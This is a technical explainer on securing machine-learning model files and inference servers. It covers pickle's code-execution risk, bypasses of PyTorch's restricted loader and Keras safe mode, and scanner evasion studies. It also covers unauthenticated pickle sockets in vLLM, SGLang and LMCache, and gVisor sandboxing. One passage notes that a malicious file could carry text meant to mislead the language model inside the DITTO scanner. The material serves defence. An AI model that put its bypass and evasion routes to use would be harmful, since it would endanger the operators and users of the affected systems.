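Pickle can save almost any Python object because a pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the object. Python runs these instructions on a small stack machine, where each one adds values to the top of a pile or takes them off. Most do routine work, such as adding a number or filling a list. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger to the few instructions that import a function or other object from a Python module, call it, or change something outside the model.

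This harmless pickle file has five instructions:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Import Python's `print` function | `print` |
| Add the text "hello" | `print`, "hello" |
| Wrap the text as a set of arguments | `print`, ("hello") |
| Call the function with those arguments | `None` |
| Stop and return the top value | empty |

A program that loads this file gets back `None`, Python's empty value, because `print` returns nothing. By then, "hello" is already on the screen. Inspecting the object after loading is therefore too late, because any code hidden in the file has already run.

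Ordinary model files saved with pickle use the same instructions as malicious ones. To save an array of numbers, PyTorch writes an instruction to import one of its own functions and call it with the array's shape and the location of its data. Removing importing and calling from pickle would therefore break ordinary files too. Some serving systems also send pickled objects between their own processes, which creates the same problem over a network.

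### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's `torch.load` function has had a restricted mode, selected with `weights_only=True`, since version 1.13 was released in 2022. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explains that this mode replaces Python's stack machine with a stricter one that imports nothing and calls only the functions and classes on an allowlist.

PyTorch's developers recommend saving a model as a dictionary of named arrays. When the restricted loader reads such a file, it proceeds as follows:

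1. It reaches an instruction to import the function that rebuilds an array.
2. It looks up the function's name in the allowlist and uses the copy that PyTorch has already loaded.
3. It calls that function to create the array, then moves on to the next one.
4. If it reaches a name that is not on the list, it stops with an error that tells the user how to allow it.

The `print` file would fail at its first instruction. A harmless file may also fail if it contains a NumPy array or a custom array type. The user can add the missing type with `safe_globals` and try again, but the file may then fail on another missing type. A file that stores a complete model object, not just its arrays, fails under the default settings. The user can load it by setting `weights_only=False`, but this uses ordinary pickle, with all its risks.

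Starting in version 2.4, PyTorch warned users that the restricted mode would become the default, and it made the change in 2.6. mikaylagawarecki explained the change by citing a ByteDance intern who had attacked the training of large models, partly by planting code in checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training). Because the attacker was an insider, loading only colleagues' files would not have helped.

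### Ways around the allowlist

CVE-2025-32434, a flaw published in April 2025, showed that `weights_only=True` had not been safe in any PyTorch version before 2.6. PyTorch also had an older format, TorchScript, which stores a program together with the model's weights. Even in restricted mode, `torch.load` passed any TorchScript file it recognised to a separate loader, which did not apply the allowlist. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, credits the discovery to Ji'Zhou. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

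PyTorch's developers had already fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0 by blocking that route in restricted mode. The same version made restricted mode the default, so the flaw affected only people who had followed security advice and turned the mode on before then, and who stayed on an older version. vLLM was among the projects affected. Its developers had tried to fix a flaw in their own model loading by adding `weights_only=True`, but according to Corgea's *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0*, this did not solve the problem until PyTorch was also upgraded.

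NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026) describes a later flaw of a different kind, in which a crafted checkpoint could corrupt memory in the restricted loader and potentially run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) attributes the flaw to missing validation in the loader and rates it 8.8. An allowlist controls which functions a file can call, but the loader must also check that the values in the file are valid. PyTorch's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0.

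*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports another bypass. The attack replaces a module whose name is on PyTorch's allowlist, so the name no longer refers to the code that PyTorch's developers approved. This works because loaders don't check whether the surrounding Python installation is intact. Qin and colleagues, writing three months later, knew of no way to misuse the genuine functions on the list. The list therefore seems sound so far, but it protects only users whose Python packages are also trustworthy.

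### Safetensors, byte by byte

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file holds arrays of numbers and a description of them, and cannot make the loader import or call anything.

A safetensors file has three parts, according to the library's online documentation, docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and lists each array's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the raw numbers.

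Suppose a file holds one array called `w`, with two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers. Each number takes four bytes, so the six numbers take 24. The header is:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

This is 57 characters long. The format allows spaces at the end, and seven of them bring the header to 64 bytes. The whole file is then 96 bytes long:

| Bytes of the file | Contents |
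|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The number 64, which is the header's length |
| 8 to 71 | The header and its seven spaces |
| 72 to 95 | The six numbers |

The offsets count from the start of the data, not the start of the file. The second offset marks where the array ends, so `[0,24]` means bytes 0 to 23 of the data, and a second array would have to start at byte 24.

To load the array, a program reads those 24 bytes and treats them as two rows of three numbers. It can also read one array without reading the others, or fetch only the header over the web. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* includes an example that fetches the header for GPT-2, an early language model. One array listed there has 768 four-byte numbers, so its offsets are 3,072 bytes apart.

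The loader still has to treat the header as untrusted, because an attacker can write any numbers in it. It makes these checks:

- The header is no longer than 100,000,000 bytes, so a false length cannot make the loader process an enormous header.
- The header starts with `{` and is valid JSON, with no name used twice.
- Each array starts exactly where the previous one ended.
- The space given to each array matches its shape and number type, and the multiplication does not overflow.
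- The data ends where the last array ends.

Some of these checks exist because of an outside audit. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI arranged for two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits to spend a week reviewing the library in March 2023. In *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) reported ten findings, none of high severity, and found no way for a safetensors file itself to run code.

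One of the more serious findings was that the loader ignored extra data at the end of a file. An attacker could append a second model in another format, so that two programs loaded different models from the same file. To prove it, the auditors made their PDF report double as a ZIP archive of such files. They also found that a very large shape could overflow the size calculation. The result could happen to match the offsets, so the loader would accept the file and the program might crash later. The crash would be a nuisance, but Rust, the memory-safe language the library is written in, stops the program before it reads beyond the array.

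Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings within about a month. It left the tenth unfixed, a minor issue with arrays that have no elements, because PyTorch produces such arrays and rejecting them would break real models. The auditors also recommended replacing JSON with a custom binary header, since JSON readers handle details such as repeated names differently. Hugging Face kept JSON, which is probably reasonable for a format already in wide use, but anyone who writes a separate loader has to make it as strict as the reference library.

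GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, also holds data and no code, but bugs in programs that read it can still let a crafted file corrupt memory.

### Keras safe mode

A text format can be as dangerous as pickle if the loader uses the text to decide what to run. Keras, a framework for building neural networks, saves a model as a ZIP archive containing a JSON file that describes its layers. To rebuild the model, Keras reads the names of Python classes from this file, then imports and calls those classes.

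Keras's safe mode is on by default and was meant to block Lambda layers, which let a model's author include their own Python code in the file. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found several ways to run code with safe mode still on.

| Flaw | How a file got past safe mode | Keras's fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | It named an ordinary Python function as if it were a layer | Import only from a short list of trusted modules |
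| CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | It used Keras's own functions, including one that turns safe mode off | Accept only objects that Keras is designed to save, and block several internal functions |
| CVE-2025-9905 | It used the older HDF5 format, for which Keras silently ignored the setting | Apply safe mode to that format too |

The first two fixes limited what a file could name. The first fix's list of trusted modules was still too broad, because it covered nearly everything in Keras, a large library not written to withstand hostile callers. PyTorch's allowlist names individual functions and types, so it is easier to review.

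The third flaw also revealed a disagreement about what safe mode was for. Google's security team, which handles reports for Keras, at first declined to fix it and told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". Keras's developers then fixed it in version 3.11.3. Users have had little reason to doubt that safe mode was secure. In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, words such as "safe" in a setting's name or documentation strongly influenced how secure people thought it was.

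The same researchers found similar flaws in Skops, a library for sharing models made with scikit-learn, a popular toolkit for traditional machine learning. Skops lists the unfamiliar types in a file and asks users to approve each one. But it checked one part of a function's name and used another to decide what to run, so a user could approve something harmless and Skops would run something else. Version 0.12.0 fixed this.

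### Code that comes with the model

A model's weights are useless without code that specifies how to combine them. For well-known designs, that code is already part of a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers. A new design often comes with its own Python files, stored in the repository next to the weights, and the user's machine has to run them.

Transformers runs Python files from a model's repository only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. PyTorch Hub, which loads models from GitHub repositories, has a similar option called `trust_repo`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that this code runs with the same privileges as any other Python program the user starts. Storing the weights in safetensors does not protect against malicious code in the Python files, because the loader runs those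 files separately.

Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Their method partly relied on file names, so some of these models may load without the custom code. Almost two thirds of the repositories with custom code were for text generation, and new ones appeared most often around the release of major models. On PyTorch Hub, all 26 repositories needed custom code.

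The researchers also ran general-purpose code analysers on these repositories, and the results mostly show how hard automatic review is. One of them, Bandit, found at least one weakness in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but most of its warnings concerned a harmless Python statement that programmers use for testing. Another tool looks for signs of malware, and more than 80% of its matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics format.

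Hugging Face scans uploads and displays warnings, while PyTorch Hub does no scanning. The trust option in Transformers is a sound default because no code from the repository runs until the user agrees. But the user must either accept everything in the repository or give up on the model, and few people will read the code first. Siddiq and colleagues reviewed about 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what agreeing means.

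An attacker who takes over a respected author's account can also change the code after users have come to trust it. Users can guard against this by downloading a specific revision that somebody has reviewed. A digital signature can show who published the files, but not whether they are safe.

### Scanning files before loading them

A model scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them. It lists what the file would import and checks those imports against a list of known dangerous ones, a list of approved ones, or both. Hugging Face runs one such tool, PickleScan, on uploaded models and displays the result.

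The names of the functions a model file uses are weak evidence of whether it is malicious. Python's `getattr` function, which fetches a named part of an object, can help an attacker reach something dangerous, but files for the popular YOLO image-recognition models also use it to rebuild the model. Flagging `getattr` therefore causes false alarms about YOLO files, though a scanner that ignores it may miss attacks.

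Qin and colleagues measured this on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. They compared three existing scanners with their own, DITTO, which simulates the stack machine and uses a language model to assess how the file uses each suspicious function.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
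| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The error rates cover only the files that each scanner could read. This makes PickleScan look more accurate than it is, because its 0% rate excludes seven malicious files that none of the three older scanners could open. Those files use packaging that PyTorch and other frameworks can unpack but those scanners cannot. DITTO avoids the problem by using the framework's own code to find the pickle instructions.

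DITTO's results also depend on the language model it uses. It missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default model, but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A malicious file could also contain text written to mislead the model. DITTO withstood a preliminary test of this kind, but a determined attacker could try many variations.

Other researchers tried to evade scanners and mostly succeeded. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) tested four scanners on 133 functions that an attacker could use, and most of the scanners missed all or nearly all of them. Pradhan and colleagues tried their attacks on ten scanners and four model hubs, and their most effective attack evaded detection 63% of the time. Scanner developers can add each published trick to their lists, but Python has so many packages that attackers will usually have another function to try.

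False alarms may do as much damage as misses. In a sample of popular new repositories, Qin and colleagues found 8,859 files with a scan result from Hugging Face and another 685 pickle files without a valid one. About a third of the files with a result were labeled "caution", and 21 were labeled "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found them harmless. Malware is unlikely to survive long in popular repositories, so the "unsafe" label may still be right elsewhere. But people who use well-known models will mostly see false warnings and may learn to ignore them.

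Scanning makes sense for a hub, which can use it to find crude attacks among millions of uploads. But a clean scan does not justify loading a stranger's pickle file without restrictions.

### How much pickle remains

Developers have largely stopped using pickle for new models. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 9.3%. *PickleBall* reported pickle files in 44.9% of repositories in March 2025, and 21% offered only pickle. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because *PickleBall* included popular repositories of any age, and many older ones keep a pickle copy next to a safetensors version. It also identified formats by file extension, which can overcount.

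Safetensors' share is harder to determine. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that 41% of 22,834 model files in 4,023 repositories were safetensors. It classed the other 59% as unsafe, but these included files in ONNX, a format that scikit-learn's documentation describes as the most secure option for saving its models. Safetensors' share has probably risen since. In *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), Hugging Face described it as the default format for distributing models on its hub.

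According to the same announcement, Hugging Face was working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch might save models as safetensors. This could matter more than further persuasion, because PyTorch's save function was the most common source of unsafe files in the 2024 study. Many people use pickle simply because that function produces it.

### What safer loading costs

For an ordinary language model, safetensors has almost no drawbacks. The weights are plain arrays, and the model's code is usually in a library already. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the files also load around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. When a repository has both safetensors and pickle files, Transformers loads the safetensors copy, so a leftover pickle file is a risk mainly to people who use other software.

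Restricted loaders can reject models that need more than arrays. *PickleBall* found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle had at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some libraries respond by turning the restriction off for everyone. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so inside its own loading function, so its users lose PyTorch's safer default without choosing to.

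The same researchers built a loader, also called PickleBall, that tries to avoid this trade-off. It analyses a library's source code to find which functions that library's models need, then allows only those. In their tests it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. This is a clear improvement for libraries like Flair, whose models PyTorch's general list rejects. But one in five harmless models failed to load, including 36 of the 51 YOLO models, and an engineer under pressure to get a model running will probably turn off a loader that fails that often.

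Data-only formats have similar gaps elsewhere. Converting a scikit-learn model to ONNX reduces it to a fixed set of mathematical operations, which can make predictions but can't be trained further. Many scikit-learn models cannot be converted. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, can safely save a model as JSON because all its models share one structure. Its developers still recommend pickle for distributed training because the JSON file omits some settings.

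An owner can remove most of these drawbacks by converting a model once, before sharing it. A user who receives only a pickle file can also convert it, but the converter has to load the file first. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the safetensors project's own conversion script loaded files without restrictions, so a malicious model could take over the machine during conversion. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and a confirmation prompt. It is safer to convert with PyTorch's restricted loader. If that rejects the file, the user can convert it on an isolated machine that holds no credentials and copy out only the new safetensors file.

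## Protecting messages between the processes of a serving system

A company that keeps pickle out of its model files may still be using it in the messages that its inference server's processes send each other.

Large models need many processes because they often don't fit on one GPU, or even one machine. vLLM's engine core sends its scheduling decisions to the workers, which also exchange partial results. Bigger deployments add more links. In disaggregated serving, one group of machines processes the prompts and another generates the answers, so the first group must send the KV cache to the second. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for coordinating inference servers, passes requests from a front end to a router to a worker. A separate channel, described in NVIDIA's *Request Plane*, carries updates on what the workers have cached, which help the router choose a worker.

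Some deployments also keep cached results in a separate program. LMCache, which works with vLLM and similar servers, stores them in ordinary memory or on disk so the GPUs don't have to recompute them. When LMCache runs as a standalone server, vLLM's workers send it commands to store, look up, retrieve and clear data.

Outsiders are not supposed to send these messages, and developers have often left out the checks they would put on a public interface.

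### How a private socket becomes reachable

Many of these systems use ZeroMQ, an open-source library for passing messages between programs. One program opens a socket (a connection point) and binds it to an address, and the others connect to it. ZeroMQ carries plain bytes, so a Python program has to convert its objects to bytes and back. ZeroMQ's Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step.

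This adds little risk if only the server's own processes can reach the socket. But if other machines can reach it and nothing checks who is connecting, a stranger can send a pickle that runs code on the server. As with model files, checking a message after unpickling it is too late. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes this mistake in another inference server, which unpickled each message before checking its type.

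Operators can expose such a socket without meaning to. SGLang's feature for generating images and other media opened a ZeroMQ socket on the address the operator set with `--host`. The default was loopback, but according to Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang*, the installation guide used `--host 0.0.0.0` in every serving example. An operator who only wanted to let users reach the model would also have exposed the internal scheduler to them.

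Careful configuration did not always protect messages between processes. vLLM's `--kv-ip` setting specifies the private address for moving cached data between machines, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* explains that the underlying PyTorch component listened on all of the machine's addresses, whatever the operator entered.

### ShadowMQ

In 2024, the security company Oligo noticed that Meta's Llama Stack unpickled messages from an unauthenticated ZeroMQ socket. It then found nearly identical code in other projects and named the pattern ShadowMQ. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* covered the findings in November 2025. The table follows Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, except for vLLM, whose developers give a different account.

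| Project | Identifier | What the developers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Moved users to a new engine without the flaw, but did not patch the old one |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added HMAC, a check that the sender knows a shared secret |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
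| SGLang | None at the time | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Nothing |

Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed, but vLLM's developers decided not to fix it, according to their advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*. They said the change would be invasive and the old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and they told anyone still running it across several machines to use a secure network. A copy of the advisory, GitHub's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), lists 0.10.0 as the patched version, presumably because the developers had removed the affected code by then.

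Oligo blames copying between projects. The evidence is strong for SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Oligo says Modular borrowed from both. But developers can also make this mistake independently, since `recv_pyobj` makes it easy. Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) describes the same flaw in LightLLM, which received pickled data over WebSockets rather than ZeroMQ.

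Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet by searching for the bytes that open every ZeroMQ connection. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and Oligo says only that some of the sockets clearly belonged to production inference servers, so the total is not a count of vulnerable AI systems.

The flaw kept appearing after Oligo's report. Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities* described two more SGLang features that unpickled messages from untrusted senders, and Orca published before SGLang's maintainers had responded. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, says version 0.5.10 addresses both. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* listed another exposed SGLang socket, in a backup feature. SGLang's developers had written a safer unpickler that blocks a list of dangerous functions, but CERT/CC reported that attackers could bypass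 it because the list was incomplete.

Two vulnerability records appear to describe the same scheduler socket in KTransformers, another program for running large models. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-34754 · Kvcache Ai · Transformers* (2026) listed versions before 0.5.4 as affected. Three months later, Lutra Security's *ktransformers Unauthenticated Pickle Deserialization RCE via ZMQ* (2026) listed versions up to 0.6.3. Operators who upgraded to 0.5.4 because of the first record may therefore still have been exposed.

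### The LMCache flaw

On October 7, 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, a flaw in LMCache's standalone server. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that an attacker could run code on the server by sending it one message, without logging in. The flaw had been present since version 0.3.9, released a year earlier, and no fixed version existed.

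LMCache repeated the ShadowMQ mistake, even though its messages used msgpack, by decoding one of msgpack's "extension types" with pickle. By itself, msgpack holds only data, such as numbers, text and lists, but extension types let a sender label a block of bytes with a type number and leave the receiving program to decide how to decode it. LMCache ran pickle while still reading the message's arguments, before it checked what kind of message it had received. PyTorch's restricted loader had a similar gap when it handed TorchScript files to a less strict loader.

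In a June blog post, LMCache (2026) openly described how workers that could not share memory with the server pickled their cached data and sent it over ZeroMQ.

JFrog rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 when other machines can reach the server. LMCache listens only on loopback by default, but its example Kubernetes setup listened on every address. The official container images also ran the server as root, the account with full privileges inside the container.

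Before there was a patch, JFrog's disclosure gave operators a workaround, which was to keep the port on the local machine or a trusted network. This was easy for a single machine but less useful to teams that shared a cache between machines, since any machine that could still connect could run code. Attackers could also learn from the disclosure where to look, and JFrog's advisory gave operators no way to tell whether someone had already attacked them.

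The fix came within nine days. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), an entry dated October 16, lists version 0.5.6 as safe. LMCache's developers removed pickle from these messages and restricted them to an approved list of msgpack types. They also changed the example setups to listen on loopback and stopped running the containers as root.

LMCache's *Deployment Guide* tells operators to upgrade workers and servers together, because new versions reject data in the old untyped format. This makes upgrades harder, but a server that still accepted the old format could have remained vulnerable.

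LMCache's developers are phasing out ZeroMQ in favour of gRPC. According to LMCache's *Request Transport*, they define the gRPC messages with protobuf, a language for specifying a message's fields and their types.

### What each remedy stops

| Remedy | A stranger sends a malicious pickle | A stranger sends a valid command, such as "clear the cache" | A worker that an attacker has taken over sends a malicious pickle |
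|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only format with a fixed schema | Stops it | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| Encryption and authentication at both ends | Stops it | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| Loopback or a private network | Stops it unless the stranger gets onto the machine or network | Same | Does not stop it |
| Removing the channel | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |

With a fixed schema, the sender and receiver agree in advance on what each message may contain, and the receiver rejects anything else. Msgpack alone does not guarantee this, as LMCache showed. A strict format also can't prevent every bug in the program that reads it. llama.cpp has a server that lets other machines use its computing power, and ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a flaw, unrelated to pickle, that let unauthenticated senders corrupt the server's memory and potentially run code.

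Authentication covers some of what a schema misses. With HMAC, the sender uses a shared secret to compute a short code for each message, and the receiver checks the code before decoding anything. HMAC does not hide the message, so someone watching the network could copy cached data derived from users' prompts. Preventing that requires encryption. MemKV, another cache server, combines encryption with authentication, according to MinIO's *Transport & Auth*. LMCache can now require a key on both ZeroMQ and gRPC, but its *Configuration Reference* shows that authentication is off unless the operator supplies one.

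Removing the channel is the most complete remedy, but it is possible only if the system can work without it. For example, LMCache doesn't open this port when it runs inside a single vLLM process. Developers can also leave rarely used features off by default, as LMCache does with a feature that runs Python scripts sent by the caller. According to its documentation, operators should treat enabling this feature as allowing full remote code execution.

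### Why loopback cannot connect two machines

Suppose machine A has the private address 10.0.0.1 and machine B has 10.0.0.2. Both run vLLM, and the operator wants them to share one LMCache server on machine A.

If LMCache on machine A listens only on 127.0.0.1, vLLM on the same machine can use it. On machine B, 127.0.0.1 refers to B itself, which has no cache server. Connecting from B to A's network address, 10.0.0.1, also fails because LMCache isn't listening on that address.

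The operator could make LMCache listen on 10.0.0.1, which lets machine B connect, along with every other machine that can reach that private address. Listening on 0.0.0.0 would also work, but it opens the port on any public address that machine A has. Guides often use 0.0.0.0, probably because the same command then works on every machine. A two-machine guide from Mooncake, a storage system for KV caches, uses it to start one of its services, and the quick-start command for LMCache still uses it too.

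LMCache's new Kubernetes example runs a separate cache server on each machine, which the local vLLM processes reach over loopback. The machines then can't reuse each other's cached data unless the operator turns on LMCache's optional feature for sharing between cache servers, which needs its own network ports. For two machines to exchange data, at least one has to listen on an address the other can reach. The operator can limit access to that address with a firewall rule that admits only the other machine, or with mutual TLS where the software supports it.

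### What vLLM and SGLang assume about the network

vLLM's security documentation describes all communication between machines as "insecure by default" and says that operators must put the machines on an isolated network. vLLM applies this to PyTorch's own messages, transfers of cached data and the traffic that splits a model across machines. Anyscale made the same assumption about Ray, and it fails in the same way once an attacker is inside the network.

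Advisories have nevertheless treated some of these sockets as serious vulnerabilities. Two covered flaws in vLLM's integration with Mooncake, which unpickled messages from the network. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) rated the first flaw 9.0 in March 2025, and OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025) rated the second 10.0 six weeks later.

SGLang's installation examples also rely on protection from outside the program. Its official Docker Compose file uses `--host 0.0.0.0` and gives the container direct access to the host's network, so Docker does not shield the internal ports. According to Antiproof, standard deployments therefore exposed the scheduler socket on every network interface.

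Blocking the internal ports one by one is unreliable. vLLM assigns some of these ports dynamically, so they may change when the server restarts, according to an answer on vLLM's forum in *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*. A safer firewall rule blocks all outside traffic except to the port that users need, and allows internal traffic only between the machines that run the model.

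## Running AI workloads under gVisor

Keys, firewall rules and strict message formats make it harder for an attacker to run code inside an inference server. If an attacker still succeeds, an ordinary container offers limited protection because it shares the host machine's kernel. gVisor, a sandbox that Google released as open source in 2018, puts a second kernel between the server and the host kernel. It doesn't need a virtual machine, and it works with Docker and Kubernetes, so operators can usually keep their existing containers.

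### What happens to a system call

An ordinary container sends its system calls directly to the host's kernel. Linux can filter some of these calls, but the kernel enforcing the filter is the one the attacker is trying to exploit. gVisor's developers argue that such filters offer little protection unless they are tailored to each program. This is especially hard for GPU software, which depends on `ioctl`, a catch-all system call that sends device-specific commands to a driver.

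Under gVisor, a program called the Sentry does the kernel's job. Its developers rewrote much of Linux for it in Go, a memory-safe language. When a sandboxed process calls `getpid` to ask for its own process number, the following happens:

1. A filter that gVisor has installed in the host kernel catches the call before the kernel acts on it.
2. The host kernel sends the process a signal, and the code that handles the signal passes control to the Sentry.
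3. The Sentry looks up the number in its own list of the sandbox's processes.
4. The Sentry returns the number, and the process carries on.

gVisor's *Platform Guide* calls this method of interception Systrap, and it is the default. The host kernel reports the attempted call but never answers it. The process number doesn't even exist outside the sandbox.

Other calls need some help from the host. For example, when one sandboxed process is waiting for data from another, the Sentry may call the host kernel to pause the waiting process. The Sentry determines which host calls to make, within limits set by a second filter. In most configurations, this filter stops the Sentry from starting a new program on the host or opening a network connection through the host's functions. Sandboxed processes can still start programs and open connections because the Sentry has its own versions of these functions.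 To break out, an attacker would normally have to exploit a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the host kernel, which shares no code with the Sentry.

In gVisor's original design, the Sentry could not open files on the host. It sent each file request to the Gofer, a separate process with slightly more privileges. These round trips were slow, so in June 2023 gVisor's developers changed the default to let the Sentry access the container's files directly. This presumably gives an attacker who has taken over the Sentry slightly more access, though the Sentry still can't access the host's other files.

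### How a GPU command reaches the driver

The Sentry can't replace the GPU driver, because only NVIDIA's own driver, which runs in the host kernel, can operate the hardware. gVisor therefore includes nvproxy, a stand-in driver that forwards approved commands to the real one. The operator has to enable nvproxy.

A program controls an NVIDIA GPU by sending `ioctl` commands to a few special device files. One common command asks the driver to create an object, which is how the driver keeps track of the resources a program is using. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design document for nvproxy, explains how such a command gets through:

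1. The program fills in a block of parameters with the type of object it wants and the memory address of further details, then calls `ioctl`.
2. gVisor intercepts the call, and nvproxy looks up the command and the object type in its list for the installed driver version. If either is missing, the command fails.
3. The Sentry copies the parameters and the further details into its own memory, and replaces the program's address with the address of its copy.
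4. The Sentry sends the command to the host, where the second filter checks that the command is on the approved list.
5. NVIDIA's driver carries out the command.
6. The Sentry copies the results back into the program's memory.

nvproxy can copy the parameters correctly only if its definitions match the driver's layout exactly. NVIDIA doesn't promise to keep that layout the same between releases, so nvproxy has a separate set of definitions for each driver version it supports. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, the developers tested the sandbox with many programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on GPUs, and approved the commands those programs needed. As of May 2024, the approved commands didn't cover graphics or video.

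Most of the data moves between the program and the GPU through shared memory. The program asks the driver to set up this memory, and the Sentry handles that request. The program and the GPU then exchange data without making system calls, so the data doesn't pass through the Sentry.

### What an attacker can still reach

Code inside the sandbox can still reach any flaw in NVIDIA's driver that an approved command can trigger. gVisor blocks access to flaws in the driver features it leaves out, but the number of such flaws is hard to estimate. According to the 2023 design document, NVIDIA published driver vulnerabilities in batches every three to four months, with too little detail to tell which ones nvproxy could have stopped.

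gVisor's second filter is also weaker for GPU commands. It can see a command's number but not the parameters in memory, and one of the approved commands is a wrapper whose parameters select from a long list of further commands. nvproxy checks those too, but if an attacker has taken over the Sentry, the host's filter can't tell a permitted one from a forbidden one.

GPUs can also read and write the computer's main memory by themselves, through direct memory access (DMA). These transfers involve no system call, so gVisor cannot intercept them. Its developers say that gVisor does not validate DMA buffers, the memory regions used for these transfers, and adds no hardware isolation beyond what NVIDIA's driver sets up. The sandbox therefore depends on the driver and the hardware to keep the GPU out of other programs' memory.

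gVisor's *TPU Support* says the same about TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Newer TPUs use a Linux interface that could in theory restrict which memory the chip can reach, but users have to configure this themselves.

gVisor's developers conclude that operators must keep their NVIDIA drivers up to date whether or not they use the sandbox. It is still worth having for GPU work, because the driver is only one part of what an ordinary container exposes. An attacker who gets into an inference server through a malicious pickle file, for example, can't go on to exploit most flaws in the rest of the Linux kernel. But gVisor does nothing to separate users inside one server, such as Alice and Bob in the vLLM experiment. Its developers recommend a separate sandbox for each customer.

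### Where the time goes

Bogomolov (2023) acknowledged in *Releasing Systrap* that intercepting system calls is one of gVisor's biggest performance problems. A program's slowdown therefore depends largely on how many system calls it makes.

A model that is already running makes few system calls, because its weights are in the GPU's memory and the program and the GPU communicate mostly through shared memory. The server still makes system calls to accept connections, read requests and send answers. Starting up requires more system calls. Python searches the filesystem for its libraries, which Modal (2025), a company that rents out computing by the second, identifies as the main reason that ordinary container starts are slow. The server must then read gigabytes of weights from disk.

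*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes AI agents for healthcare running under gVisor on Kubernetes. It reports that gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and about 20% to 40% overhead to sequential file reads. The agents called models on Amazon's Bedrock service, which took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer, so the connection delay was at most 1% of the wait. The agents seldom had to wait for file reads, but an inference server must wait for them while it loads a model.

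As an illustration, suppose a model has 16 GB of weights, the disk storing them delivers 2 GB per second, and the 40% figure applies.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 8 s | 11.2 s | 40% |
| Reading the weights, then 10 seconds of GPU work | 18 s | 21.2 s | 18% |
| Reading the weights, then 24 hours of GPU work | 24 h 8 s | 24 h 11.2 s | 0.004% |

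The delay hardly matters for a server that runs all day, but it matters much more to serverless GPU providers, which start a container when a request arrives and stop it soon afterwards.

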